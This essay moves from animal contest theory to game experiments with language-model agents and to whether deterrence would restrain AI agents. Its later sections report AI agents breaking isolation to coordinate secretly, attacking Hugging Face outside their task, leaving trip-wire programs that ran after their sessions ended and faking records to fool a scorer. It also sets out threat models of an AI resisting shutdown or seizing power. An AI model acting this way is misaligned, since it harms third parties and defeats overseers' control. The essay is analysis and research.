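Free riding is hardly a problem here, since only two fish share the client and the male gets much of the benefit. He is also larger than the female, so chasing her is fairly safe. A male that had to chase a stronger fish for the benefit of ten others would be in the same position as the punishers in the earlier calculation. Raihani and colleagues suggest that punishment in response to one's own losses may have been a step towards punishment by people who have lost nothing.

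### Learning from other animals' fights

Bystanders can also influence a contest without punishing anybody, by remembering what they saw or, like song sparrows, overheard. Rufus Johnstone added such eavesdroppers to the Hawk-Dove game in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (2001). They play Hawk against an opponent that lost its last contest and Dove against one that won.

One might expect this to reduce fighting, since eavesdroppers avoid the most dangerous opponents. Johnstone found that it increases fighting. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give formulas for the stable mixture, which produce these figures for V = 2:

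| | C = 4 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 10% |
| Doves | 10% | 50% |
| Eavesdroppers | 40% | 40% |
| Contests that escalate | 44% | 3.75% |
| Contests that escalate without eavesdroppers | 25% | 1% |

The share of Hawks is V/C with or without eavesdroppers, so eavesdroppers only replace Doves. Eavesdroppers attack in half their contests, while Doves never attack. At C = 4, replacing Doves with eavesdroppers lowers the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.125.

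Eavesdropping still benefits the individual enough to persist. All the animals are equally strong, but a win is evidence of an animal's strategy. At C = 4, 69% of recent winners are Hawks, compared with 31% of recent losers, so giving way to winners avoids many fights. Winning also becomes more valuable, because a Hawk that has just won takes the prize from any eavesdropper it meets next, while a Hawk that has just lost has to fight it. The difference is worth 1.2 on average in the next contest alone, in addition to the prize of 2. Losing becomes more dangerous because eavesdroppers attack recent losers.

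Baker and colleagues found that the effect shrinks as eavesdroppers make more mistakes. In one version of their model, fighting returns to its original level when observation is no better than guessing. They also found that when opponents are very closely related, Doves take over and fighting stops.

Johnstone's result depends heavily on the animals being equally strong. In *Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007), the stronger animal always wins, and each animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's. An animal that sees another win therefore learns that the winner is probably strong. Suppose that strength is spread evenly through the population, that a fight costs each contestant as much as the prize is worth, and that animals that don't fight share the prize. Without eavesdropping, the strongest third of animals are willing to fight. In groups of three where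 animals watch each other, one that has already won a fight should challenge another winner only if it is among the strongest 7% of the population, and one that has lost should never do so. Eavesdropping reduces aggression for every distribution of strength considered in the paper, as long as strength varies at all.

The two models differ in other ways too, but most real animals vary in strength, which favours the more peaceful prediction. On the other hand, Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt assume that an observer always starts a fight with the loser, so their eavesdroppers are more cautious only towards winners.

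### A reputation for fighting back

In Johnstone's model, a victim that fights hard and loses gets the same reputation as one that runs away. Retaliators would benefit more if reputation recorded whether an animal had fought back. *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (McElreath, 2003) extends the Hawk-Dove game to include reputations that help individuals known to defend themselves.

A simple calculation shows how much such a reputation could be worth. Suppose that one fight is enough to earn it, that the victim will meet n more potential attackers, and that each has heard about the fight with probability q. Those that have heard share peacefully, and the victim gives way to the rest. Fighting back loses the victim (C − V)/2 on average, and each informed opponent later gains it V/2, so it should fight if

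nq > (C − V)/V.

With V = 2 and C = 4, it needs more than one informed opponent, and with C = 20 more than nine. A weaker animal that would lose four fights out of five needs three when C is 4. (As before, the formula ignores lasting injuries.)

In repeated meetings, retaliation can deter later attacks only if the same attacker returns and has learned from the fight. Through reputation, it can deter them even if the victim never meets that attacker again, or the attacker is a Hawk that never learns, as long as other animals find out what happened and adjust their behaviour. A record of real fights is also harder to fake than an angry appearance, so reputation partly solves the problem of bluffers that look fierce and then run.

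But learning an opponent's record may take a potential attacker time or effort. Berger and De Silva (2021) study this case in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*. Suppose that a potential attacker can give up 0.1 of its payoff to learn whether an opponent fights back, again with V = 2 and C = 4. If fewer than 5% of opponents fight back, it does best to attack without checking. If more than 90% do, it does best to display to everyone. In between, it does best to check. So when nearly all opponents fight back, attackers don't check reputations, and an animal that has stopped fighting back is as safe as the rest. Retaliators can benefit from their reputation only while enough other animals don't fight back to make checking worthwhile.

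Third parties might also gain from a reputation for punishing, which would help with the free-rider problem. *The evolution of punishment through reputation* (2011) notes that punishers usually earn less than some non-punishers in earlier models, and argues that those models may have neglected the threat that comes from being known as a punisher. *Third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) says that people may also reward a punisher because they think the punishment was just. It also reports that people who help the victim get larger rewards, so a bystander interested only in its reputation would do better to help the victim than to punish the attacker.

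Aggressors can also benefit from being feared. In *Evolution of spite through indirect reciprocity* (2004), Johnstone and Redouan Bshary showed that selection can favour an attack that harms both animals if it makes observers less likely to attack the aggressor. Suppose that such an attack reduces the aggressor's payoff by s, and that nq later opponents who know of it share instead of attacking. The attack is worthwhile if nqV/2 exceeds s. This is the condition for fighting back, with s in place of (C − V)/2, and it applies whether or not the aggressor was provoked. Reputation favours retaliation over unprovoked attack only if observers treat the two differently, which requires them to know which animal attacked first.

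## How AI agents behave in games of attack and retaliation

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments in which AI agents play games of attack and retaliation. An AI agent is a system that pursues tasks over many steps and can act on other systems, including other agents. In most of these experiments, the agent is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researcher describes the game in a written prompt, the model replies with a move, and the researcher keeps score.

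Most of the experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of Hawk-Dove. In the usual version, two players that cooperate get 3 points each and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting corresponds to attacking, so a victim that expects another attack gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by giving way, as in a Hawk-Dove game where V exceeds C. These experiments therefore leave out the hardest case for retaliation, in which the victim does worse by fighting back than by giving way.

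### Tournaments with selection

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In six of them, two language models competed against ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat and Grim. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase higher-scoring strategies gained copies and lower-scoring ones lost them. Every match had a fixed chance of ending after each round, and the prompt stated that chance.

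Retaliation can deter defection only if another round is likely enough. A player that defects once against tit-for-tat, then cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates, scores 5 and then 0 instead of the 3 and 3 it would get by cooperating throughout. Defecting therefore lowers its expected score if the chance of another round is above two thirds. If that chance is below half, no retaliation is severe enough to deter defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave each round a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last, so retaliation could deter defection in the first two settings but not in the third.

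Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) adjusted as this calculation suggests. It cooperated in 85% of its moves at the lowest ending chance, 77% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. GPT-4o mini (2024) cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves at the same three chances. At the highest ending chance, it still answered five out of six defections with a defection, but most matches ended before it could retaliate. It died out by the third phase, and 16 of the 24 players at the end were copies of Gemini.

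Both models retaliated reliably in longer matches. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 16% of the rounds after an opponent had exploited it, and Gemini in 3%. Both forgave more often (23% and 11%) when the researchers kept adding a player that moved at random. Among the older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), Gemini also cooperated less and reacted more to shorter expected matches.

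The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku (2024) and removed all the simple programs except a random player and one that infers its opponent's strategy. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, but the threat of retaliation can't fully explain this. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, and 40% of the time after both had defected. If its responses depended only on the previous round, an opponent that always defected would have averaged about 3.1 points per round against it, slightly more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The other models could therefore have exploited it without losing points, but they mostly didn't. By the same calculation, constant defection would have averaged 1.9 points against GPT-4o mini and 1.6 against Gemini.

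Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each setting only once, so luck may have affected which strategies took over. The response rates are more reliable, because the models made nearly 32,000 decisions. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models faced a wider range of opponents and did at least as well as the best of 240 standard strategies. They also adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy, though less well than humans do.

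### Strategies written in advance

Language models that choose one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies their moves. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024) to write complete strategies in words. GPT-4o then turned these into code. For each type of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

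The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat, and aggressive strategies did badly against them. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points per round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 3.00 against each other. Likewise, a Hawk among Retaliators scores less than the Retaliators score against each other. But against aggressive opponents, the aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 and the cooperative ones 1.55. Willis and colleagues point out that aggression is therefore also evolutionarily stable.

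They then simulated selection in groups of twelve agents, each of which drew a new strategy of its own type for every match. Agents with higher scores were more likely to leave copies, and a run ended when only one type was left. With four agents of each type at the start, 14% of 100 runs ended with only aggressive agents. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other type, 66% did. All three types average 1.94 points per round in that second starting group, so selection favours none of them at first, and the aggressive agents win about as often as expected from their initial share of 67%.

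As in the 1973 simulation, aggressive agents don't become peaceful after losing. They decline because they leave fewer copies.

Willis and colleagues also tested games in which each move had a 10% chance of being the opposite of the intended one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies then averaged 2.07 points among themselves, down from 2.99, because accidental defections started feuds. For strategies that the model had first written for a realistic scenario, such as a trade negotiation, the average fell only from 2.64 to 2.51.

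Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four models from 2025 and 2026 (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), simulating 500 runs per condition. With the plain prompt, the cooperative strategies again retaliated very consistently. Those from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with each other in every round but with aggressive opponents in only 3% of rounds, and the aggressive opponents averaged 1.08 points against them. For all four models, an aggressive strategy and its cooperative opponent earned almost exactly the same number of points, as expected if the cooperative strategy plays tit-for-tat.

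When the types started in equal numbers and the models received the plain prompt, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other models. The next table shows the share of runs that aggressive agents won when they started as eight of the twelve agents. The last column covers runs in which the model had criticised and rewritten its own strategies.

| Model | Plain prompt | Realistic scenario | After self-criticism |
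|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

The prompt evidently matters at least as much as the model. However, these populations are not equally violent. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies scored an average of 1.00 against each other, meaning they defected constantly. After self-criticism they averaged 2.43 because they had become much more willing to cooperate, which is partly why they took over more often.

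When Zúñiga Bolívar added the 10% error rate, aggressive agents won between 52% and 77% of the runs they began as a majority. For most combinations of model and prompt, their win rate was no higher than their initial share of 67%, so errors mostly removed the disadvantage of being aggressive without making aggression an advantage. The differences between companies are harder to interpret because each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, and some apparent aggression could be the result of bad programming.

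All these games have two players, so a victim can retaliate against its attacker alone, which is often impossible in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (2026) and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games about shared resources, with users copying whichever agents earned the most. In all three games, large groups ended up mostly selfish and earned little. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the games.

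### When nobody can answer an attack

A game that ends at the first attack gives a rough idea of how language models behave without the threat of retaliation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose in each round between attacking and doing nothing. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being the only one attacked. Any attack ended the game, so the victim could not strike back, and the attacker lost only the peaceful rounds that might have followed.

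The players were GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini (both 2025) and unnumbered versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Each model played itself 20 times in each of four versions of the game.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players, known length of ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, with messages | 43% |

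In the basic version, where the number of rounds was unknown, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round. GPT-5 typically justified attacking as the way to avoid the worst outcome, which is the logic of a pre-emptive strike. Claude Sonnet never attacked in this version, while the other three models attacked in 87% of their games. But when the prompt stated that there would be exactly ten rounds, Claude Sonnet attacked in every game too.

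Peace is harder to keep when players know which round is last, because by then they have no later rounds to protect. If both will attack in the last round, they have nothing to lose by attacking in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument appeared in the output of several models, and 60 of the 80 games with a known length ended in the first round.

Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signalling and reciprocity. But first-round attacks fell from 51 to 33 when messaging was allowed, even though players could not read each other's messages until the second round. The prospect of communication, or just its mention in the prompt, must have caused this drop.

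The experiment never lets victims fight back, so it can't show how many of these attacks retaliation would have prevented. It does suggest that most of these models will attack when they can do so safely.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models many more options and a much larger possible loss. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash (all 2025) played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be false, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to full nuclear war.

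Opponents seldom backed down after an escalation. They reduced their aggression after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats, and after 18% of those that reached at least the tactical use of nuclear weapons. Judging the deterrent effect would also require knowing how often they did so after milder actions. According to Payne, the few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

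In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved much like a Dove, peaceful when playing itself and easy for others to exploit. It usually announced restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents began to predict this and kept escalating, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. When it played itself in one of these scenarios, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

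GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario had a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of its eight games against other models. Opponents that had come to predict restraint were unprepared. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without deadlines but only two of six with them. A player facing permanent defeat risks little by escalating, like Grafen's intruders without a territory. But Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

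The games also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the player that had the accident knew about it, so even an opponent inclined to forgive would have had difficulty telling it from a deliberate attack. At least one accident happened in 86% of games, and accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars by escalating actions that were already extreme.

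No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. In animal contests, one side usually retreats. The prompts may explain part of this difference, since some scenarios warned that a country would lose its allies if it backed down, and one side's leader had a reputation for taking risks. The study had only 21 games and used strong role descriptions, so the results show how these models can behave in a dramatic scenario but are poor evidence of how often they would behave that way elsewhere.

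### Paying to punish

Punishment is a harder test than retaliation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the punisher gives up points. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) repeated Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's common-pool experiment with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model (2024) instead of people. Each member received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pool returned 0.4 to each of the four members. In half of the experiment, members could also punish each other anonymously, giving up as much to do so as in the human version.

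In the human data that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised the average contribution in the last round from 3 tokens to about 15. Among the models, punishment lowered contributions at all six sizes, by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. Models of three sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. The largest model punished low contributors more, as people in many cities do, but its contributions did not rise either.

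Teo also reports that the models didn't take revenge. The amount of punishment a model received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it dealt out in the next. However, the punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only what each member contributed in the current round, not earlier punishments, so the models may not have known they had been punished. The history in the printed contribution prompts lists contributions and earnings but no punishments. If the models saw only this, they could hardly have learned that low contributions risked punishment, and their failure to respond is weak evidence about whether punishment can deter them.

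Models punish reliably when instructed to. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed assigned strategies like those in Boyd and Richerson's model, and correctly identified and punished both defectors and members that failed to punish. But when the language model set the size of the penalties, defectors still took over by the second generation, apparently because the penalties were too low. When the researchers fixed higher penalties, agents switched to cooperative strategies, as Boyd and Richerson's model predicts.

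*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group whose members could sanction each other and one without sanctions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, "become free-riders", according to the paper's subtitle. Better reasoning may help a model find the strategy of leaving both contributing and punishing to others.

Earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues had two such agents collect apples in a simple video game, where each could also fire a beam that removed the other for a while. The agents fired more when apples were scarce. In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues found that agents learned to avoid a poisonous berry more easily when other agents punished those that ate it. Adding a pointless rule against eating a harmless berry helped further,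 because it gave the punishers more practice. Boyd and Richerson had already shown that punishment can maintain pointless rules.

Language models have replaced earlier agents in much of this research. They can play a new game immediately from a description, but their training also gives them habits unrelated to the game's payoffs.

### Familiar games, imaginary losses and equal players

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues noticed that the models wrote strategies based on game theory even when the prompt disguised the game as a negotiation. A model that retaliates may therefore be following standard advice instead of working out what retaliation would achieve. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results, because no published source describes how to play against other language models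 when a match may end at any time. But the general advice to defect when a game is likely to end soon is standard in textbooks.

Teo's experiments suggest that some models rely on such general advice. The Qwen models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect more when the prompt announced the final round. The larger and newer models Chupilkin tested did reason backwards from the last round, although that is also a textbook argument.

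Behaviour can also depend on details that should make no difference. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that switching the prompt from English to Vietnamese often reversed which models did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dividing all the payoffs by ten led to more defection, although it leaves the best strategy unchanged. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes checking for such effects by keeping the game the same while varying the player's description, instructions and memory format, and running 30 simulations of each variant. Few of the experiments described here were checked nearly as thoroughly.

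The payoffs are only points, so losing a simulated nuclear war leaves a model unchanged, whereas an injured stag may never breed again. V and C affect the model's choices only because it is prompted to take them into account. Points do have consequences in the tournaments with selection, where low scores eliminate a strategy, but the researcher decides how strongly scores affect survival. Payne and Alloui-Cros, for example, squared each strategy's relative score to speed up selection.

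Finally, both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have the same options and payoffs, so neither can be stronger. In the models of animal fights, being weaker was one of the main reasons to stop fighting back. One of the nuclear powers in Payne's study was ahead in technology and the other in conventional forces, but neither was clearly weaker overall. A simple test would give one AI model a 70% or 80% chance of winning each fight, make losing a fight worse than giving way, and check whether the other model still retaliates.

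## Whether the conditions for deterrence hold among AI agents

An AI agent might try to seize computing power, money or access that other agents are using. One reassuring argument is that the others would fight back or join forces, so the seizure would not be worthwhile even for an agent that pursued only its own goal. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests deliberately building such a coalition, an "AI Leviathan" in which many agents would cooperate, with human help, to stop any one agent from taking control, much as groups of people have united against would-be tyrants. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that a state that came close to a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to disable the project.

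Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also expect reprisals but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that fear of retaliation makes attacks larger instead of rarer. They analyse conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals, but the logic also applies to two AI agents. In their example, an AI system that killed only the chief executive who was trying to shut it down would face reprisal from many other people, so it would do better to disable everyone who might respond. Humans have the same reason to disable the AI system permanently.

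In their model, each side can either attack or ignore the other. The table shows the payoff to the side named on the left.

| | Other side attacks | Other side ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

Both sides choose at the same time in this game, so nobody can retaliate. Suppose instead that the victim of a surprise attack can still fight back with probability r, and that both sides get 1,000 if it does. Attacking then earns 5,000 − 4,000r on average, which is less than the 3,000 from peace if r is more than one half. The victim also gains by fighting back, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. So even with these pessimistic payoffs, retaliation can prevent attacks if victims are usually still able to fight back.

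### Unequal strength and many copies

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by their power relative to humanity. People can reliably control a low-power system, and a high-power system could defeat humanity at little risk to itself. Only systems in between have to weigh the danger of a fight. The same should be true among AI agents, and the range of relative power in which an agent has to weigh that danger may be narrow. In the animal models with V = 2 and C = 4, an attacker that would win more than 83% of fights should attack even a Retaliator.

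A coalition can make up for some inequality. Hendrycks says a Leviathan works as long as no agent is stronger than all the others combined, but warns that power is often very concentrated. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the computing power in the fight. An agent with 30% of the world's computing power would then beat one with 5% about 86% of the time, so it should attack. If the victim had a single ally of its own size, the attacker's chance would fall to 75%, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. Deterrence may therefore not require everyone to unite, but the ally still needs a reason to risk a fight it could have stayed out of.

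Weapons help weak humans against strong ones, because a small person with a pistol can defeat a large person. Hendrycks doubts that AI agents will have an equivalent, since a robust AI system with few vulnerabilities may be hard to destroy.

Agents of unequal strength don't have to fight. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from the war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If one side would win 80% of the time, it can expect 64% and the other side 16%. Both can still gain from peace by sharing the 20% that war would destroy, but the result looks like dominance because the stronger side gets at least 64%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence between countries is likely to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving,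 and a balance between agents could shift for the same reason.

Copying makes it harder to count the independent parties in a conflict among AI agents. Salib and Goldstein point out that if millions of copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they are best described as a single decision-maker. A population of a million agents might therefore contain only a few independent parties, too few to form a coalition against the largest.

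An incident in July 2026 shows how readily similar agents can join forces. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a system they used to install software. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have wanted clues about how the test was scored. METR found that of 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

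The group's size made the attack stronger and did not restrain it. But Hugging Face was an outsider, so we can't tell from the incident whether the agents would have united against an attacker within the group. The agents developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP for managing shared infrastructure, but their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

Similarity might even prevent attacks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes an argument some decision theorists make about very similar opponents. An agent can reason that its opponent will probably make the same choice it does, so if it attacks, it should expect an attack. This reasoning would keep two copies from attacking each other without any threat of retaliation, but it gives neither a reason to spare a third agent that reasons differently.

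### Whether the victim can respond

A Retaliator deters attack only if it survives the first blow, and Maynard Smith and Price's simulated animals usually did. An attack on software could be much more decisive, since an agent that changes its victim's passwords, deletes its working files and stops its server may end the contest in one move. This is an inference from how such systems work, and nobody has measured how often agents could do this to each other.

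*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the case for pessimism about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks. It starts with nuclear deterrence. If a first strike succeeds with probability π, an attack takes resources worth I, and a failed attack brings destruction worth D, striking first is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds

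(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I = 5 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 950 if a first strike has a 10% chance of working, but only about 17 if it has a 90% chance. The paper then argues that the race to AGI has no equivalent of a second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. That conclusion depends on a total lead, since a rival only somewhat behind could still do harm, and the nuclear formula would then apply again.

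Most seizures by ordinary agents would probably be less dramatic, such as taking more than a fair share of a common resource. Victims can easily respond, but often only in ways that hurt everyone. Hammond and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agents reacted to one agent's over-exploitation by taking more themselves, so the resource ran out sooner.

A victim can also arrange retaliation that happens after its defeat. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked humanity. This might harm the attackers badly and people only modestly, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware. They also argue that an off-switch for dangerous AI doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, because even an imperfect one makes conflict riskier. With the payoffs in their table, a victim's response would have to work more than half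 the time to deter an attack.

Agents could make similar arrangements. In the ExploitGym incident, agents set up programs that METR calls "trip-wires". These activated when an agent submitted its task and sent information to the message board after that agent had stopped running. The agents did this to learn about the scoring, but the same technique could delete an attacker's files after its victim had been shut down.

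Automatic retaliation is dangerous when it goes off by mistake. Hammond and colleagues compare it to the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", a system designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. They also cite an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

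### What an attacker can lose

In the simplest game, attacking a Retaliator is worse than displaying by half the loss from injury (C/2), so deterrence fails if attackers have little to lose. An AI agent may have less to lose than an injured stag. If its operator can restore it from a backup, the agent loses only the work it has done since the last copy and the time it takes to restart.

Suppose V is 2 and the complete loss of an agent would make C 4, but a backup recovers 95% of that loss, which reduces C to 0.2. A Hawk among Retaliators then gets only 0.1 less than they do, and Retaliators have to make up 91% of the population to keep Hawks out, compared with 33% when C is 4. An attacker needs only a 55% chance of winning to prefer fighting to sharing.

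Backups also make victims bolder. At C = 0.2, a victim should fight back unless the attacker would win more than 91% of fights. When the stronger agent would win between 55% and 91% of the time, it gains by attacking and the weaker one gains by resisting. The animal tournaments had a similar result when injuries were mild. On this reasoning, agents with good backups would be less likely to submit to each other and more likely to fight constantly.

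Restoring an agent from a backup does not return stolen money, reinstate a revoked password or make a leaked secret private again. Retaliation that causes such losses could still deter an agent that is otherwise easy to restart.

Some agents had nothing to lose even without a backup. In the ExploitGym incident, many agents believed that they would fail if the scorer saw that they had got the answer illegitimately. METR reports that recruiters on the message board looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin the recruited agents' chances. One recruiter told an agent that it would suffer "NO scoring value loss" because it had already seen the answer. These agents resemble Grafen's intruders without a territory. The recruiters got information from the experiments, while the agents they recruited took the risk.

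An attacker's most serious loss may come from its developer. If a developer traces an attack to one of its models, it can retrain or withdraw that model, which affects every copy. Suppose a model's future use is worth 20 to it, and each attack has a 10% chance of leading to its withdrawal. The model then loses 2 on average from each attack. Taking the whole prize from a victim that gives way gains it only 1 more than sharing, so attacking leaves it worse off on average, however weak the victim is.

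Salib and Goldstein see a flaw in this kind of deterrence, because companies routinely replace old software and have a strong incentive to replace an AI system whose goals differ from their own. A system that expects to be replaced has little more to lose by misbehaving. In the example, if the developer will soon replace the model and its remaining use is worth only 2, its expected loss from the risk of withdrawal is only 0.2, which no longer deters it.

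Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, partly so that they have something to lose. Courts could then fine them or bar them from certain business, with small penalties for small offences. Some experts worry that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances conflicting rights and would not prevent a shutdown. But property also gives an agent resources for an attack, so the proposal could undermine parity while giving attackers more to lose. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on agents improving their own abilities without human oversight.

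Withdrawal can reduce aggression even if agents never think about it. A developer that removes aggressive models leaves fewer of them in use, just as Hawks among Retaliators leave fewer offspring. But this works only after attacks have happened, and one attack by a sufficiently powerful agent could do most of the damage.

### A future to protect

In the models of repeated contests, the threat of later hostility can deter a surprise attack between two equal opponents only if they expect more than two meetings on average. Many AI agents do one task and then stop. An agent that books a hotel room may never deal with the hotel's agent again, and if it does, it may not remember the booking.

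Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to inspire little trust by default, because people can deploy them remotely and create or delete them easily. They suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that it can build a reputation, as sellers do on online marketplaces. This would help only if an agent with a bad record couldn't return under a new identifier and be treated like any other agent. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds two requirements from economics: others must be able to monitor behaviour accurately, and the agent must care enough about the future.

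The ExploitGym agents had some continuity, although each run was limited. The agent that started the message board called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task became its designated successor and directed much of the work. METR notes that resetting an agent's container (its isolated environment) would have returned its memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. The board could therefore have preserved a record of who had helped or cheated whom after the agents lost their own memory of it. It is less clear what a successor loses when others hold its predecessor's behaviour against it.

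The model or the company behind an agent may outlast the agent. If a hotel's agent cheats customers, the hotel may lose business for years. Deterrence could then work through the company, if it controls its agents well enough to stop them from cheating.

Salib and Goldstein rely more on the benefits of trade than on fear of revenge. Suppose each round of trade gives each side 100 more than it would get if the two ignored each other. In their game, attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000 compared with ignoring it, so an attacker gives up more than it gains if the two can expect more than twenty further rounds of trade. A destroyed opponent can't trade, so the prospect of losing that trade deters an attack even if the victim can't retaliate.

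Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when the two sides can trade, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. They cite the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that informal norms settle disputes well in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein expect an economy of advanced AI systems to be large and impersonal, and therefore to need laws.

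### Finding out who attacked

Retaliation deters an attacker only if it is more likely to hit the attacker than anyone else. If a victim can't tell which of two agents attacked it and strikes one at random, the innocent agent loses as much on average as the guilty one, so being peaceful gives it no advantage.

Computers can record behaviour in far more detail than a biologist watching deer can. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and many of the agents stated plainly what they were doing and why. The investigation was still difficult. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 worth of AI usage, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A victim would normally have no access to an attacker's reasoning.

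Records can also be false. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, that agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not investigators or victims. But the same technique could help an attacker hide what it had done or make another agent look responsible.

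The response also has to come in time. Agents gained control of some Hugging Face servers on 11 July. By the next morning, many of the agents had stopped running, including all the central coordinators that METR identified. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. By then, retaliation could have harmed OpenAI or its models, but not the runs that had led the attack.

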